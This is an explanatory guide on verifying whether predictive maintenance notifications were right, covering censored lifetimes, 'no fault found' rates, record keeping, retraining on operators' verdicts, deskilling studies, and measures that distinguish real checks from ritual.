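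Under the Act as adopted, the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as utilities and the evaluation of employees, and on 2 August 2027 for safety components of regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A company whose system may be high-risk should check the dates in the current consolidated text of the Act, because the amendment determines whether the first group of duties already applies.

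## Finding out whether a notification was right

A plant can judge its limits, and its operators' decisions to overrule them, only if it learns which notifications were right. This is hard because a correct notification leads to a repair that prevents the predicted failure, and the old part, which holds the evidence, is usually scrapped.

### How a repair hides the answer

Suppose a crew fits a new bearing because of a notification, and the pump then runs well for a year. The old bearing may have been about to seize, or there may have been nothing wrong with it. This is what the plant observes if nobody investigates:

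| | The machine had a fault | The machine was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts the notification | Runs well after the repair | Runs well after the repair |
| Operator rejects the notification | Breaks down, perhaps weeks later | Runs well |
| System sends no notification | Breaks down | Runs well |

A manager who counted only the failures that happened would class every accepted notification as a false alarm, so the system would look worse the more reliably the plant acted on its notifications. A breakdown after rejecting a notification is easier to see, but it counts against the rejection only if somebody connects the two events.

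When a machine leaves service before it fails, statisticians call its recorded lifetime a censored observation. The machine lasted at least that long, but nobody knows how much longer it would have run. According to *SurvCF(t)* (2026), most predictive maintenance datasets are heavily censored and contain few machines that ran to failure.

Ignoring censored lives makes machines look less durable than they are. Suppose a plant has ten bearings of one type. Four fail, after 6, 8, 9 and 11 months, and the plant replaces the other six at 12 months while they still work. The average of the four known lives is 8.5 months, although six of the ten bearings lasted at least a year. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) warns that this bias can lead a plant to replace machines too often. It uses a standard correction, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which counts each bearing that was still working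 when replaced as having survived for at least 12 months.

The correction works better for replacements made on a fixed schedule than for those prompted by notifications. It assumes that the replaced machines would have lasted as long as others of the same age. A predictive maintenance system is meant to flag machines that will fail soon, so this assumption is false if the system works. Statistics alone therefore can't show whether the replaced machines were failing.

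Even the recorded date of a fault can be wrong. *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* (2024) notes that operators may not record a fault until they notice its effects or make their next inspection round. If a system detects a fault on Monday and the operator enters it on Thursday, an automatic comparison with the records counts three days of correct detection as false alarms.

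### Examining the parts that come off

A crew can recover much of the lost evidence by examining the parts it removes. For a bearing, that means labelling it with the notification number, cutting it open and looking for damage on the ring where the vibration indicated a fault.

Aviation and railway engineers have long dealt with parts that turn out to have nothing visibly wrong with them, a result they call "no fault found". In *What are the safety implications of no fault found?*, Pelham (2020) applies the term whenever a check doesn't identify a reported fault, and cites an estimate that such cases cost airlines $200,000 per aircraft a year.

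*No Fault Found events in maintenance engineering Part 1* (Khan, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) collects figures from several industries. British Airways removed an average of 8,000 components a month in 1992, and its workshops found no fault in 14 percent of them. The airline had first suspected that 33 percent of unscheduled removals were no-fault cases, but a task force that checked the data could positively identify only 13.8 percent. The trade magazine Aircraft IT MRO (2020) also gives a figure from South American air forces.

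| Setting | Share with no fault found |
|---|---|
| British Airways, all components, 1992 | 14% of removals |
| British Airways, certain avionics, 1992 | 30% of removals |
| Some South American air forces | 20% of unscheduled removals |
| Railway point machines, which move the rails at junctions | 11.3% of faults |
| Common railway signalling equipment | Up to 50% of failures |

Most of these cases began with a crew's report or a built-in test, not a machine-learning forecast, so a plant can't assume the same percentages for forecasts. They could be higher. Air International (2023) quotes a warning that predictive maintenance may increase the number of parts with no fault found, because parts are removed early. For example, a bearing with weeks of life left may have a crack too small for the workshop's usual test to detect.

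"No fault found" is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. Some faults appear only when the part is hot or under load. Khan and colleagues also describe aircraft maintenance crews who replace three units at once because that is quicker than finding the bad one. The two sound units then go to the workshop and are recorded as "no fault found". Datacentre repairs have the same problem. *HardwareDx* (2026) notes that when technicians unplug and refit several components together, nobody can easily tell which one was faulty.

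Sometimes the inspection is less reliable than the system it is meant to check. Granström (2008), in *Management of condition information from railway punctuality perspectives*, describes a detector on a Swedish ore line that measures how hard each wheel strikes the rail. Train drivers had to inspect the wheels it flagged, and they often reported no fault. A team then joined the drivers for a trial covering 145 trains, with the lower of the detector's two limits reduced to produce more cases. The detector sent 48 notifications, and the team confirmed 43 of them.

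Of the other five, one probably came from start-up problems in the trial, and for another the team had measured the wrong carriage. The remaining three may have involved wheels that were slightly out of round, which is very hard to see. Granström concluded that the detector sent no false alarms at its normal limits and that the drivers' inspections were the likely source of the problem. A driver might walk 450 metres along the train and miss the damaged patch because it was behind a brake pad or facing the rail. If the railway had treated the drivers' reports as the truth, it would have adjusted a detector that was already working.

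The machine's behaviour after a repair is also evidence of whether the notification was right. Khan and colleagues describe an airline procedure in which an engineer replaces a suspect component with one known to work. If the same fault returns on the next flight or soon after, the original component may have been sound and goes back into stock. If the fault does not return, the component goes to the workshop for testing. A plant can do much the same by measuring the pump again after the repair. If the peak at 177 cycles a second is still there with a new bearing, the old bearing was probably not the cause. If the peak has gone, the diagnosis is more likely to be right, though the crew may have fixed the problem by doing something else during the repair, such as tightening a bolt.

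### Following up rejections and silent machines

When an operator rejects a notification, the plant needs to set a date to check the machine again. If the system predicted a failure within 30 days, that date is day 30. If it gave only an anomaly score, the plant has to choose a period, such as the time until the next planned stop. If the machine has broken down or clearly deteriorated from the suspected fault by then, the notification was right. If the readings are stable and the operator's explanation still holds, it was probably a false alarm. If the readings are stable but there is no explanation, the plant won't know whether the notification was right until a crew opens the machine.

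The plant can estimate how many machines keep running through the period despite a growing fault by opening a random sample of the machines for which operators rejected a notification. The sample has to be random because crews left to choose would open the machines that already worried them.

A lack of complaints does not show that the notifications were right. After the trial on the ore line, Banverket, the Swedish rail administration, ran another in which carriages with the strongest impacts were taken out of service, whatever the driver saw. It asked the train companies to report any that turned out to be in good condition. It received almost no reports and considered this satisfactory. The detector may well have been right each time, but a company that repaired a carriage without recording its condition would also have had nothing to report.

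Misses are even harder to count, because there is no notification to follow up. Granström estimates that the ore-line detector has an 80 to 85 percent chance of recognising a damaged wheel. It misses some because it is too short to catch every wheel at the moment when the train's bouncing presses the damage onto the rail.

Inspecting machines that the system has not flagged costs the invented plant more than it saves, so parts that crews replace on a fixed schedule are a better source of evidence about missed faults. The system did not select these parts, and examining them costs little because crews have already removed them. After every breakdown, somebody should also check whether the system had sent a notification and, if so, what happened to it.

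### One record per notification

The evidence arrives in pieces, from different people and sometimes months apart, so it needs a single place to collect. A record for the invented plant could grow in these stages:

| Stage | What goes into the record |
|---|---|
| Notification arrives | Machine, time, readings, limit, suspected fault, forecast period, version of the rule or model |
| Operator decides | The decision, the reason for it, the evidence and anything left unchecked |
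| Crew does the work | Each part replaced, in order, and the readings before and after |
| Someone examines the part | Predicted fault, different fault, no fault found, or not examined |
| Forecast period ends | The machine's condition, if nobody has repaired it |
| Record closes | Right, false alarm, wrong diagnosis or unknown; the cause of any error |

A breakdown without a notification gets a record of its own, marked as a miss.

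Records need to allow "unknown" as a verdict. Otherwise, whoever closes the record will tend to enter an unexamined part as a success or a false alarm, depending on what they already think of the system. "Not examined" and "no fault found" also need to be separate entries. If they are combined, a plant that examines no parts will seem to have many false alarms.

The cause of a false alarm determines the remedy. In the experiments reported in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, as in existing systems, faulty sensors and cables were the main cause of false alarms. A plant that records only "false alarm", and not the cause, might raise the alarm limit when the actual fault is a damaged cable.

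People can also record a symptom instead of its cause. Granström studied Swedish delay statistics that attributed 3,045 hours of train delays to the overhead wire and only 105 to pantographs, the arms on train roofs that collect current from the wire. But damaged pantographs had caused many of the wire faults. Anyone relying on those figures had little reason to press the train companies to maintain their pantographs better.

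*Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) accepted that a fault had occurred if two of three sources agreed: the operators' log, the fault codes from the machine's controller and the maintenance records. Experts reviewed the unresolved cases. A plant could adopt the same rule for its final verdict, but the rule is reliable only if the sources are independent. If a technician copies "bearing damage" from the notification onto the work order, and the operator copies it into the log, the rule will confirm the fault even though nobody has looked at the bearing.

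### What 200 records can show

In another hypothetical workshop, operators use the readings and a brief inspection to decide whether a crew should open a machine. After a year, the workshop has established whether each of 200 notifications was right.

| Operators' decision | Notifications | Proved right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| Rejected | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Total | 200 | 34 | 17% |

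If the operators had rejected notifications at random, about 17 percent would have proved right in both groups, including 13 or 14 of the 80 that were rejected. Only four of the rejected notifications proved right. Chance alone would produce such a large gap less than once in a thousand times, so the operators' rejections carry information about whether a notification is right.

A rejected notification still needs checking, even when the operator's rejection is informative. In the invented plant, four breakdowns would cost 400,000 euros, while properly checking all 80 machines first would cost about 79,000, including repairs and the occasional fault that the check missed. The workshop should keep checking every machine and use its operators' judgement to set the order.

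The 5 percent may also be too low. Crews opened the machines behind accepted notifications, but most machines behind rejected ones were counted as sound if they got through the forecast period without failing. Suppose a crew opens a random quarter of the 76 machines that seemed sound and finds one growing fault. That would suggest about four such faults among the 76 and double the rate to 10 percent, though an estimate from numbers this small is rough.

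Sorting the rejections by the operator's reason makes them more useful:

| Reason for rejecting | Notifications | Proved right |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor or cable | 40 | 0 |
| Change in load | 25 | 1 |
| "Looked fine" | 15 | 3 |

Three out of 15 is 20 percent, slightly more than the average for all notifications, so "looked fine" seems to have been a poor reason for rejecting one. The workshop could stop accepting it without waiting for more data, since asking for a better reason takes almost no effort. Ranking individual operators on such figures would be a mistake, because a single fault changes the rate for an operator with ten rejections by ten percentage points.

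### Changing limits and adding rules

The 40 rejections for faulty sensors are a reason to fit better cables and perhaps to add a rule that recognises a flat or broken signal. Herrmann recommends that organisations look for corrections people repeatedly make to the system's output, and consider reconfiguring the system so that those corrections are no longer needed.

A workshop can also use its records to work out what a higher limit would have done. Suppose raising the vibration limit would have prevented 70 of the 200 notifications, two of which were right. At 500 euros a check, the higher limit saves 35,000 euros. Missing even one of those two faults would cost 95,000 euros more than a planned repair. But vibration from a failing bearing usually keeps rising, so both faults might have crossed the higher limit later. The workshop has to check the stored readings against the higher limit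 to see whether a later notification would still have left time for a repair.

A lower limit is harder to test. Stored readings show how many more notifications it would have produced, but the machines concerned didn't trigger one at the time, so for most of them nobody knows whether they had a fault. The workshop would have to try the lower limit for a while and investigate the additional notifications. The plant should decide beforehand who has the authority to start such a trial.

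A plant can add rules as well as move limits. The pump manufacturer in Herrmann's chapter does this once its team has worked out what set off the anomaly detector. Suppose the detector flags a pump whose flow has fallen while its speed is unchanged. An analyst finds that the inlet pressure fell in the same hour, and a technician finds a clogged inlet filter. They might then add a rule that the filter may be blocked if flow falls by 10 percent and inlet pressure by 20 percent within an hour at constant speed.

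The next operator can then go straight to the filter, and the rule stays in place even if a later version of the detector no longer reacts to the pattern. Herrmann concedes that some might see the translation as unproductive extra work, but reports that it gives the service team and analysts a feeling of control. He also wants the new rules to reach the departments that design and build the pumps, so they could fit a filter that clogs less easily. He gives no figures on how many rules the team has added or how often they are right. A rule drawn from one clogged filter could easily be too narrow or too broad, so the team should test it on past data from other pumps before relying on it.

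Another way to use people's knowledge is to combine their rules with the model. In *Human-in-the-Loop Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance of Workstations*, experts who find a prediction about a computer wrong explain in ordinary language how they would have decided. The developers translate the explanation into a rule that gives a score between 0 and 1. The final score is a weighted average:

*C* = *αM* + (1 − *α*)*F*

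Here *M* is the model's score, *F* is the score from the experts' rules, and *α* is the weight given to the model. A rule counts for more when the new case resembles the one that prompted the rule. If the model gives a pump 0.8, a rule about recent greasing gives 0.1 and *α* is 0.7, the combined score is 0.59, and the pump moves down the list but stays on it. The score is used to rank machines and is not a probability of failure.

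Before using a rule at a different organisation, the developers compare the system's performance on that organisation's past data with and without the rule. A plant could run the same test, but its value depends on how the data define a failure. The workstation system counts errors and warnings in the period after the prediction, so a rule that does well on this measure predicts error messages, but not necessarily the machine's actual condition.

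### Retraining the model or leaving it alone

Retraining makes sense when the records show a lasting change, such as a new make of bearing with a different normal vibration, or when the plant has examined enough faults for the model to learn from. The plant should retrain only on notifications with a verdict. If the forecast period is 30 days, last week's rejections don't have one yet, and treating them all as false alarms would train the model to treat recent faults as harmless.

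It can be better to freeze the model between retrainings. If the model changes every night while the plant is also trying out a new limit, nobody can tell which change reduced the false alarms. Freezing the model also lets an investigator work out why the system sent no notification on the day of a breakdown. But a frozen model goes out of date, so the plant should set an end date for the freeze and end it early if suppliers, materials or operating conditions change.

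*HardwareDx* avoids part of the labelling problem by training its model to predict which repair will get a machine working again, rather than which component was at fault. This suits datacentres, where a repair usually follows a failure that someone has already noticed. It suits bearings less well, because if a pump was already running before the repair, the fact that it runs afterwards does not show whether the repair fixed anything. A model trained on the repairs of a crew that always replaces the bearing would learn to recommend replacing it.

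### When the model learns from mistaken rejections

In the workshop, operators rejected four of the 34 known faults, or 12 percent. Without follow-up, all four would enter the training data labelled as healthy operation.

Models can learn from labels that contain many random errors. *Human-in-the-loop Reinforcement Learning for Data Quality Monitoring in Particle Physics Experiments* (2024) reports a simulation in which the researchers reversed 30 percent of the correct labels at random. The algorithm trained on these labels became more accurate than the labels themselves, because random errors form no pattern to learn.

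Operators' errors tend to form a pattern. Suppose all four rejected faults were slow cracks in the inner ring, and the workshop had only six such cracks that year. Two thirds of the examples of that fault would then be labelled "healthy". After retraining, the model might stop sending notifications for these cracks. Operators would have no such notifications to reject, so the records would show fewer false alarms until the machines began to break down. In a separate experiment, the particle physics researchers tested labels influenced by the algorithm's own earlier output. Labels in plants can be influenced in the same way, because operators see the notification before they decide whether it is right.

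Several projects use experts to correct the labels. *Augmenting train maintenance technicians with automated incident diagnostic suggestions* (2024) describes a railway system in which designated experts review cases where the model and the maintenance crew disagree. Their corrected labels go into the next round of training. The experts have little time, and this directs it to cases where an error is certain, since the model and the crew can't both be right. It misses cases where a crew accepted a wrong diagnosis, so the experts should also review a random sample of agreements.

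*ConceptRM* (2026) needs even less expert time. It trains a filter to intercept false alarms, using users' past verdicts, which are easy to collect but unreliable, and a small number of expert labels as reference points. It trains several models on versions of the data with different amounts of error, then uses their consensus to identify the verdicts that are probably correct. The filter intercepted false alarms better than several large language models. A plant would also need to know how many warnings of real faults such a filter blocks, because operators never see what it intercepts.

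Whatever method a plant chooses, it should keep some cases out of training, each with a verdict based on an examined part or a breakdown. *HardwareDx* keeps a similar "golden set" of expert-selected repairs that represent the most common kinds of failure. A plant should deliberately include its rare faults, since a few wrong rejections can erase them from what a model learns. If a retrained model misses a slow inner-ring crack that the old model caught, the old model should stay in service until someone finds out why.

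## Building the habit and keeping it over time

To catch and hold back a retrained model that misses a slow crack, a plant needs people who still test models long after the installation team has left. The difficulty of keeping them interested changes over time. While the system is new, operators get tired of false alarms. Once it works well, checking seems pointless. Later, when a new make of bearing or a new version of the model arrives, the operators' experience starts to mislead them.

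### The first months

In the invented plant, 49.5 of the original system's 58.5 notifications are false alarms. An operator who keeps walking to pumps with no fault may decide within weeks that the system is useless, so the plant should fix the most common cause of false alarms first. Suppose a batch of faulty cables produces 20 of the false alarms. Replacing the cables saves 20 checks, worth 10,000 euros, and raises the share of correct notifications from 15 to 23 percent. Checking still pays at that level, and the operators can see that their reports led to the replacement.

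In *Generative mechanisms of AI implementation*, Stohr, Ollig and colleagues studied what helps and hinders companies at this stage. They interviewed 23 people in two German cases between December 2018 and December 2019. One was a publicly funded project in which four medium-sized engineering companies spent 13 months building prototypes with researchers. The other was a premium carmaker that wanted to reduce the maintenance costs of its production tools. They describe what happened as feedback loops, some of which reinforce themselves while others level off.

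In one loop, mechanics who didn't understand how the algorithms reached their conclusions felt insecure, and some feared that a data model would replace their know-how. Their anxiety made them reluctant to help train the models. But the data scientists needed the mechanics to interpret the results, so the results got worse and the experiments slowed down.

Another loop countered the anxiety. Employees who were free to experiment without a complete business case came to understand the system better. When they told colleagues about their results, resistance fell and others joined in. At the carmaker, a project that predicted when cutters might break down helped reduce resistance in this way. Word spread slowly, though, and one manager described "an infinite number of internal meetings and presentations". Anxiety usually develops faster than these benefits, which is a reason to involve mechanics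 before the first notification arrives.

Two further loops concern knowledge and data. Training, hiring and mixed teams led to better experiments, and people learned more from those. People who studied the data closely found gaps, such as gearbox vibrations that no sensor recorded, and filling them made further analysis more useful. However, an interviewee at the carmaker complained that some colleagues had worked on elaborate models when they should have been improving the data.

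Stohr and colleagues treat resistance as an obstacle, which it was in these cases. A plant that wants operators to question the system has to be more careful, because a mechanic who says the model is wrong about a gearbox may be right even if he is also afraid of losing his job. If his objection names something that can be inspected, the plant should handle it like any other fault report, whatever his motive.

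The researchers also found weak evidence of the opposite problem. Some employees expected AI to work immediately and lost interest when it didn't. Management can reduce this disappointment by telling everyone before the launch roughly how many false alarms to expect and when it will review the number.

Employees can also describe how the system has changed their work. PrimaVera, a Dutch research project on predictive maintenance, offers a framework for studying decisions that involve maintenance staff. A related 2025 study by van Oudenhoven and colleagues, *Preparing for predictive maintenance*, examines how employees see the demands and resources of their jobs before and after a system is introduced. Demands take effort, such as extra inspections, and resources help, such as time or a say in the decision. A plant could ask its operators about both before the launch and again six months later.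 If inspections have doubled and nobody has more time for them, that helps explain why checks are getting shorter.

The framework is free and requires only employees' time. However, it records subjective experience and can't establish whether the technology or the maintenance is good, so operators may report feeling well supported even if they repeatedly accept wrong diagnoses.

### How a rule becomes a convention

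Management usually introduces checking as a rule, and a rule can lapse as soon as the project manager moves on. Herrmann argues that people keep to a convention because they have found it solves a coordination problem for their group.

Suppose the invented plant orders operators to record a cause whenever they reject a notification. For the first few weeks, most of them write "OK". Then a night-shift operator gets a notification about a pump, reads that the day shift traced the same signal to a loose bracket, and finds the bracket loose again. The entry saves her an hour. After a few nights like this, the shifts expect proper entries from each other and complain when someone leaves one blank, so the practice no longer depends on the order.

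Much of this happens in conversation. Herrmann thinks informal communication decisively influences an organisation's culture, and that management can hardly prescribe it. Management can provide occasions for it, though. The pump manufacturer's service team works with the monitoring system's developers through data analysts, and weekly meetings help refine the system. The team shared what it learned with other departments through a formal reporting system, which Herrmann would like to replace or supplement with something easier to use.

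The invented plant could hold a weekly half-hour meeting of two operators, a technician and someone who can read the recordings. They would discuss one rejected notification, one repair that proved unnecessary and any fault the system missed, then deal with operators' outstanding objections. That takes about 100 working hours a year. At 100 euros an hour, a year of meetings costs as much as two unnecessary repairs.

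Supervisors have the most influence when a challenge to the system turns out to be mistaken. Suppose an operator holds up a line for 40 minutes to inspect a pump that the system reports as healthy, and finds nothing. If the shift leader asks what made the operator suspicious and notes down the answer, others on the shift learn that they can do the same. If the shift leader asks who will make up the lost production, people will keep their next suspicion to themselves. Herrmann similarly argues that people exercise control in general when others confirm that doing so is possible and acceptable, and tell them how.

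Research in other kinds of work supports structured discussion after an event. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) pooled 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25 percent on average compared with control groups.

When a training exercise ends, everybody knows how it went, but a maintenance crew may not know whether a notification was right until someone cuts the old bearing open. The plant should wait for that result before holding the debrief, because a debrief held straight after the repair would only compare opinions. The team should also have what the operator wrote at the time. Even then, the debrief may have less effect than debriefs do on average, because the team may have dealt with the notification several weeks earlier.

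### A minimal and a demanding arrangement

Herrmann grades eight aspects of integrating AI into an organisation by how much effort they take. Five of them bear directly on the habit of questioning:

| Aspect | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Hardly relevant after initial testing | Continuous, in all relevant business processes |
| Explanations | Hardly needed after the introduction | Used throughout the organisation to justify decisions, including to partners |
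| Improving the system | Left to the supplier's new versions | A continuing task for the whole company |
| Discussing experience with the system | Not planned | Systematic, across the company and with partners |
| Learning | Unnecessary after the introduction | Organisation-wide, with exchange between partners |

Under the minimal arrangement, a plant trains its operators, tests the system and then trusts it, so nobody would notice if the model later got worse. The demanding arrangement would catch the deterioration sooner, but it would take up a lot of staff time.

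According to Herrmann, the effort grows when the technology is unfinished, when problems are exceptional, and when staff often adjust the system's output as well as accepting or rejecting it. He also warns that an extensive arrangement involves more people, whose interests may diverge, and that the effort can put companies off. He derived the grades by analysis, not from data on which arrangement works best, so a plant can use them as a list of options but can't assume that a higher grade is always better.

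The invented plant can choose different columns for different equipment. It could hold weekly discussions and debriefs about the pumps whose breakdown stops production. For the filters, it could rely on the supplier's updates and examine a sample of those it removes.

### When the system works well

In both German cases, success changed how the company spent its money. According to Stohr and colleagues, once companies can use the system effectively, they put fewer resources into experiments and need less new data. They also spend less on training as the gap in their knowledge closes. At the carmaker, employees had less freedom to experiment as the work became more focused. This was reasonable, because a company that keeps experimenting may never get beyond pilot projects.

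But the same time and money also support questioning. If the mixed team breaks up when the project ends, operators lose the analyst who could explain a strange recording. Stohr and colleagues studied only early adoption, so their work doesn't show whether questioning fades afterwards. A plant would still be wise to decide who will answer operators' questions before the project budget runs out.

Operators should check fewer notifications at this stage, because with the invented plant's improved system, checking every notification first costs more than it saves. Most of the extra cost comes from operators missing real faults, and the plant can avoid it by using checks for practice rather than to decide on repairs. For one notification in five, chosen at random, the operator does a full check and writes down a verdict, but the repair goes ahead unless the notification has an obvious cause such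 as a loose sensor. The crew then opens the old bearing, and the operator finds out whether the verdict was right.

Such a practice check costs 500 euros, so with 14 notifications the plant would spend 1,500 euros on about three of them. It would also notice early if the system got worse. If false alarms rose until only 30 percent of notifications were correct, the 9 correct ones would be among 30 instead of 14, and more of the removed bearings would turn out to be sound.

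Planted cases deal with a different weakness, people's tendency to overlook what they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in artificial images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Airports try to counter this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then telling screeners whether they caught them.

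The method only partly transfers to maintenance. An airport screener decides from the image, so a planted image tests the whole task. A maintenance operator who takes a hand-held meter to the pump will get a reading that doesn't match a planted recording, which reveals the test. The test can therefore cover only the work done at the screen. The most useful planted case may be a real notification with a false diagnosis attached. A trainer who knows the original diagnosis would reveal it before anyone orders a part.

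Planted cases also carry a risk that classroom exercises don't, because an operator who suspects a test may ignore a real fault. The plant should tell operators that tests exist, require them to treat every notification as real, and exclude any machine whose failure could hurt someone. It should not hide real notifications to test whether operators notice faults themselves, since a classroom exercise with old recordings can test that without putting equipment at risk.

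### Whether people lose the skill

Operators who rarely check may also get worse at checking. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate fell to 22.4 percent in the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. The researchers say in The Hospitalist that every participant had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that they had expected such experienced doctors to be less affected.

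The drop was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. This could be partly because unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average. The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so changes in patients or the season might also have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced the software, and that the increased workload might explain the result.

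A newer trial in Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
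|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, in an analysis that allowed for differences between individual doctors. The researchers had expected the improvement to last, but the trial did not support the hope that people learn from such software simply by using it.

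It doesn't rule out a small loss either. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with odds of finding a polyp anywhere from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher than before. They also gained nothing measurable from the software while using it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. Three of the inexperienced doctors did no more than 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

Software may be more useful as part of early training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with the software scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could easily have affected the result.

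These studies make loss of skill a reasonable worry, but they don't establish it. The skill they measured, noticing something unusual in a moving picture, is closer to hearing that a pump has grown noisier than to diagnosing a bearing from a recording. Doctors in such studies also keep performing colonoscopies with or without the software, whereas an operator with a good predictive maintenance system might go months without diagnosing a bearing unaided, which could make the loss worse.

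The Polish and Norwegian studies looked for a loss of skill and did not test a remedy, so regular unaided practice is a precaution. It can take little extra time if it is part of work that operators already do. Once a month, operators in the invented plant could walk their usual round before looking at the system, write down any pump that seems unusual, and then compare their list with the screen. The list may occasionally include a fault that the system has missed.

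### When machines, suppliers or models change

An operator's experience applies to particular machines and a particular predictive model, so when either changes, the most experienced operators have the most to unlearn. If the plant buys a new make of pump that runs more quietly, an operator with 15 years on the old pumps may reject a correct notification because the noise would have been normal on those. A software update can cause a similar mistake if the new version is better on average but worse at detecting blocked filters, which operators had learned to leave to the system.

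Changes like these often start in departments that never see a notification. Purchasing knows about the new pumps, production planning knows about the heavier liquid, and the supplier knows about the update. Each of them needs to tell the operators, including those on the night shift, before the change takes effect. Herrmann and Pfeiffer's list of management tasks includes organising tests when new algorithms come into use and regulating who may modify them. The invented plant could run a new version alongside the old one for a month without sending the new version's notifications to operators, then discuss the differences at the weekly meeting.

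After the change, the affected machines need something like a second introduction, with a check before every repair, because the plant doesn't yet know how many of the new notifications are right. Checking first wastes about 1,800 euros each time if 65 percent are right, but repairing without a check wastes about 3,000 euros if only 15 percent are.

The plant can stop checking notifications before making repairs once it has good evidence that more than 46 percent of them are right, the limit from the cost rule. If 13 of the first 20 are right, that is 65 percent, but with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 82 percent. If 26 of 40 are right, the range narrows to 50 to 78 percent, which is entirely above the limit, so the plant can stop checking first. A workshop with few notifications may need many months to reach 40, and until then it has to accept either some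 wasted checks or some risk of unnecessary repairs.

### Telling a habit from a ritual

Operators can complete every line of a checklist without expecting to find anything wrong. To anyone not watching closely, this looks just like careful work, so the plant needs measures that can distinguish the two.

One measure is the share of checks that change a decision. If operators in the invented plant check carefully, they should cancel about 85 percent of the repairs prompted by the original system and a little under 40 percent of those prompted by the improved one. If they confirm 98 repairs in 100 while a third of the removed bearings turn out to be sound, they are approving repairs without really checking. A share close to 100 percent is just as suspicious, because the operators may be rejecting everything. The right figure depends on the system, so the plant should compare the share with what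 crews find in the removed parts instead of setting a fixed target. It should also count checks that change the timing of a repair or reveal its cause, such as the missed greasing that led to the damaged bearing.

The detection rate on planted cases shows whether operators can still recognise an error, provided the plant also counts how often they wrongly reject a correct notification. The rate is imprecise when there are few planted cases. If operators catch 18 of 24 planted errors in a year, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 88 percent. A fall to 15 the next year would not prove that operators had become worse at spotting errors, though it would be worth asking why it happened.

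The third measure is the time between an operator's objection and an answer. A refusal counts as an answer if it includes a reason. This measure reflects management's performance more than the operators'. Suppose the plant answers nine objections in three days each and the tenth after 200 days. The average of about 23 days is far from any actual response time, while the median of three days gives no sign that one objection was forgotten. The plant should therefore report the median together with the age of the oldest open objection.

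People can manipulate all of these figures. An operator can enter "repair" as a first guess just to change it afterwards. Colleagues can warn each other about planted cases. A manager can shorten the recorded response time by replying "Thank you, we are looking into it." A plant that rewards good figures may therefore get them without better checks, and might have been better off with no measures at all.

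The plant can make manipulating the figures less tempting and more difficult. It can keep the figures out of bonuses and rankings, publish them only for whole teams, and let the operator who raised an objection decide whether the reply answered it. It can also vary the planted cases. Above all, it can compare the figures with evidence that operators and managers don't produce, such as the workshop's findings from examining old parts, which stay the same even if an operator invents a change of mind on a form.

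This reply is only partly convincing. Managers will want their team's figures to look good even without a bonus, and the workshop may not have time to open enough bearings to expose a problem, so the figures are best used to choose what the weekly meeting discusses. If a team has not changed any decisions in three months, someone should go with its operators on their next few checks and watch what they do.
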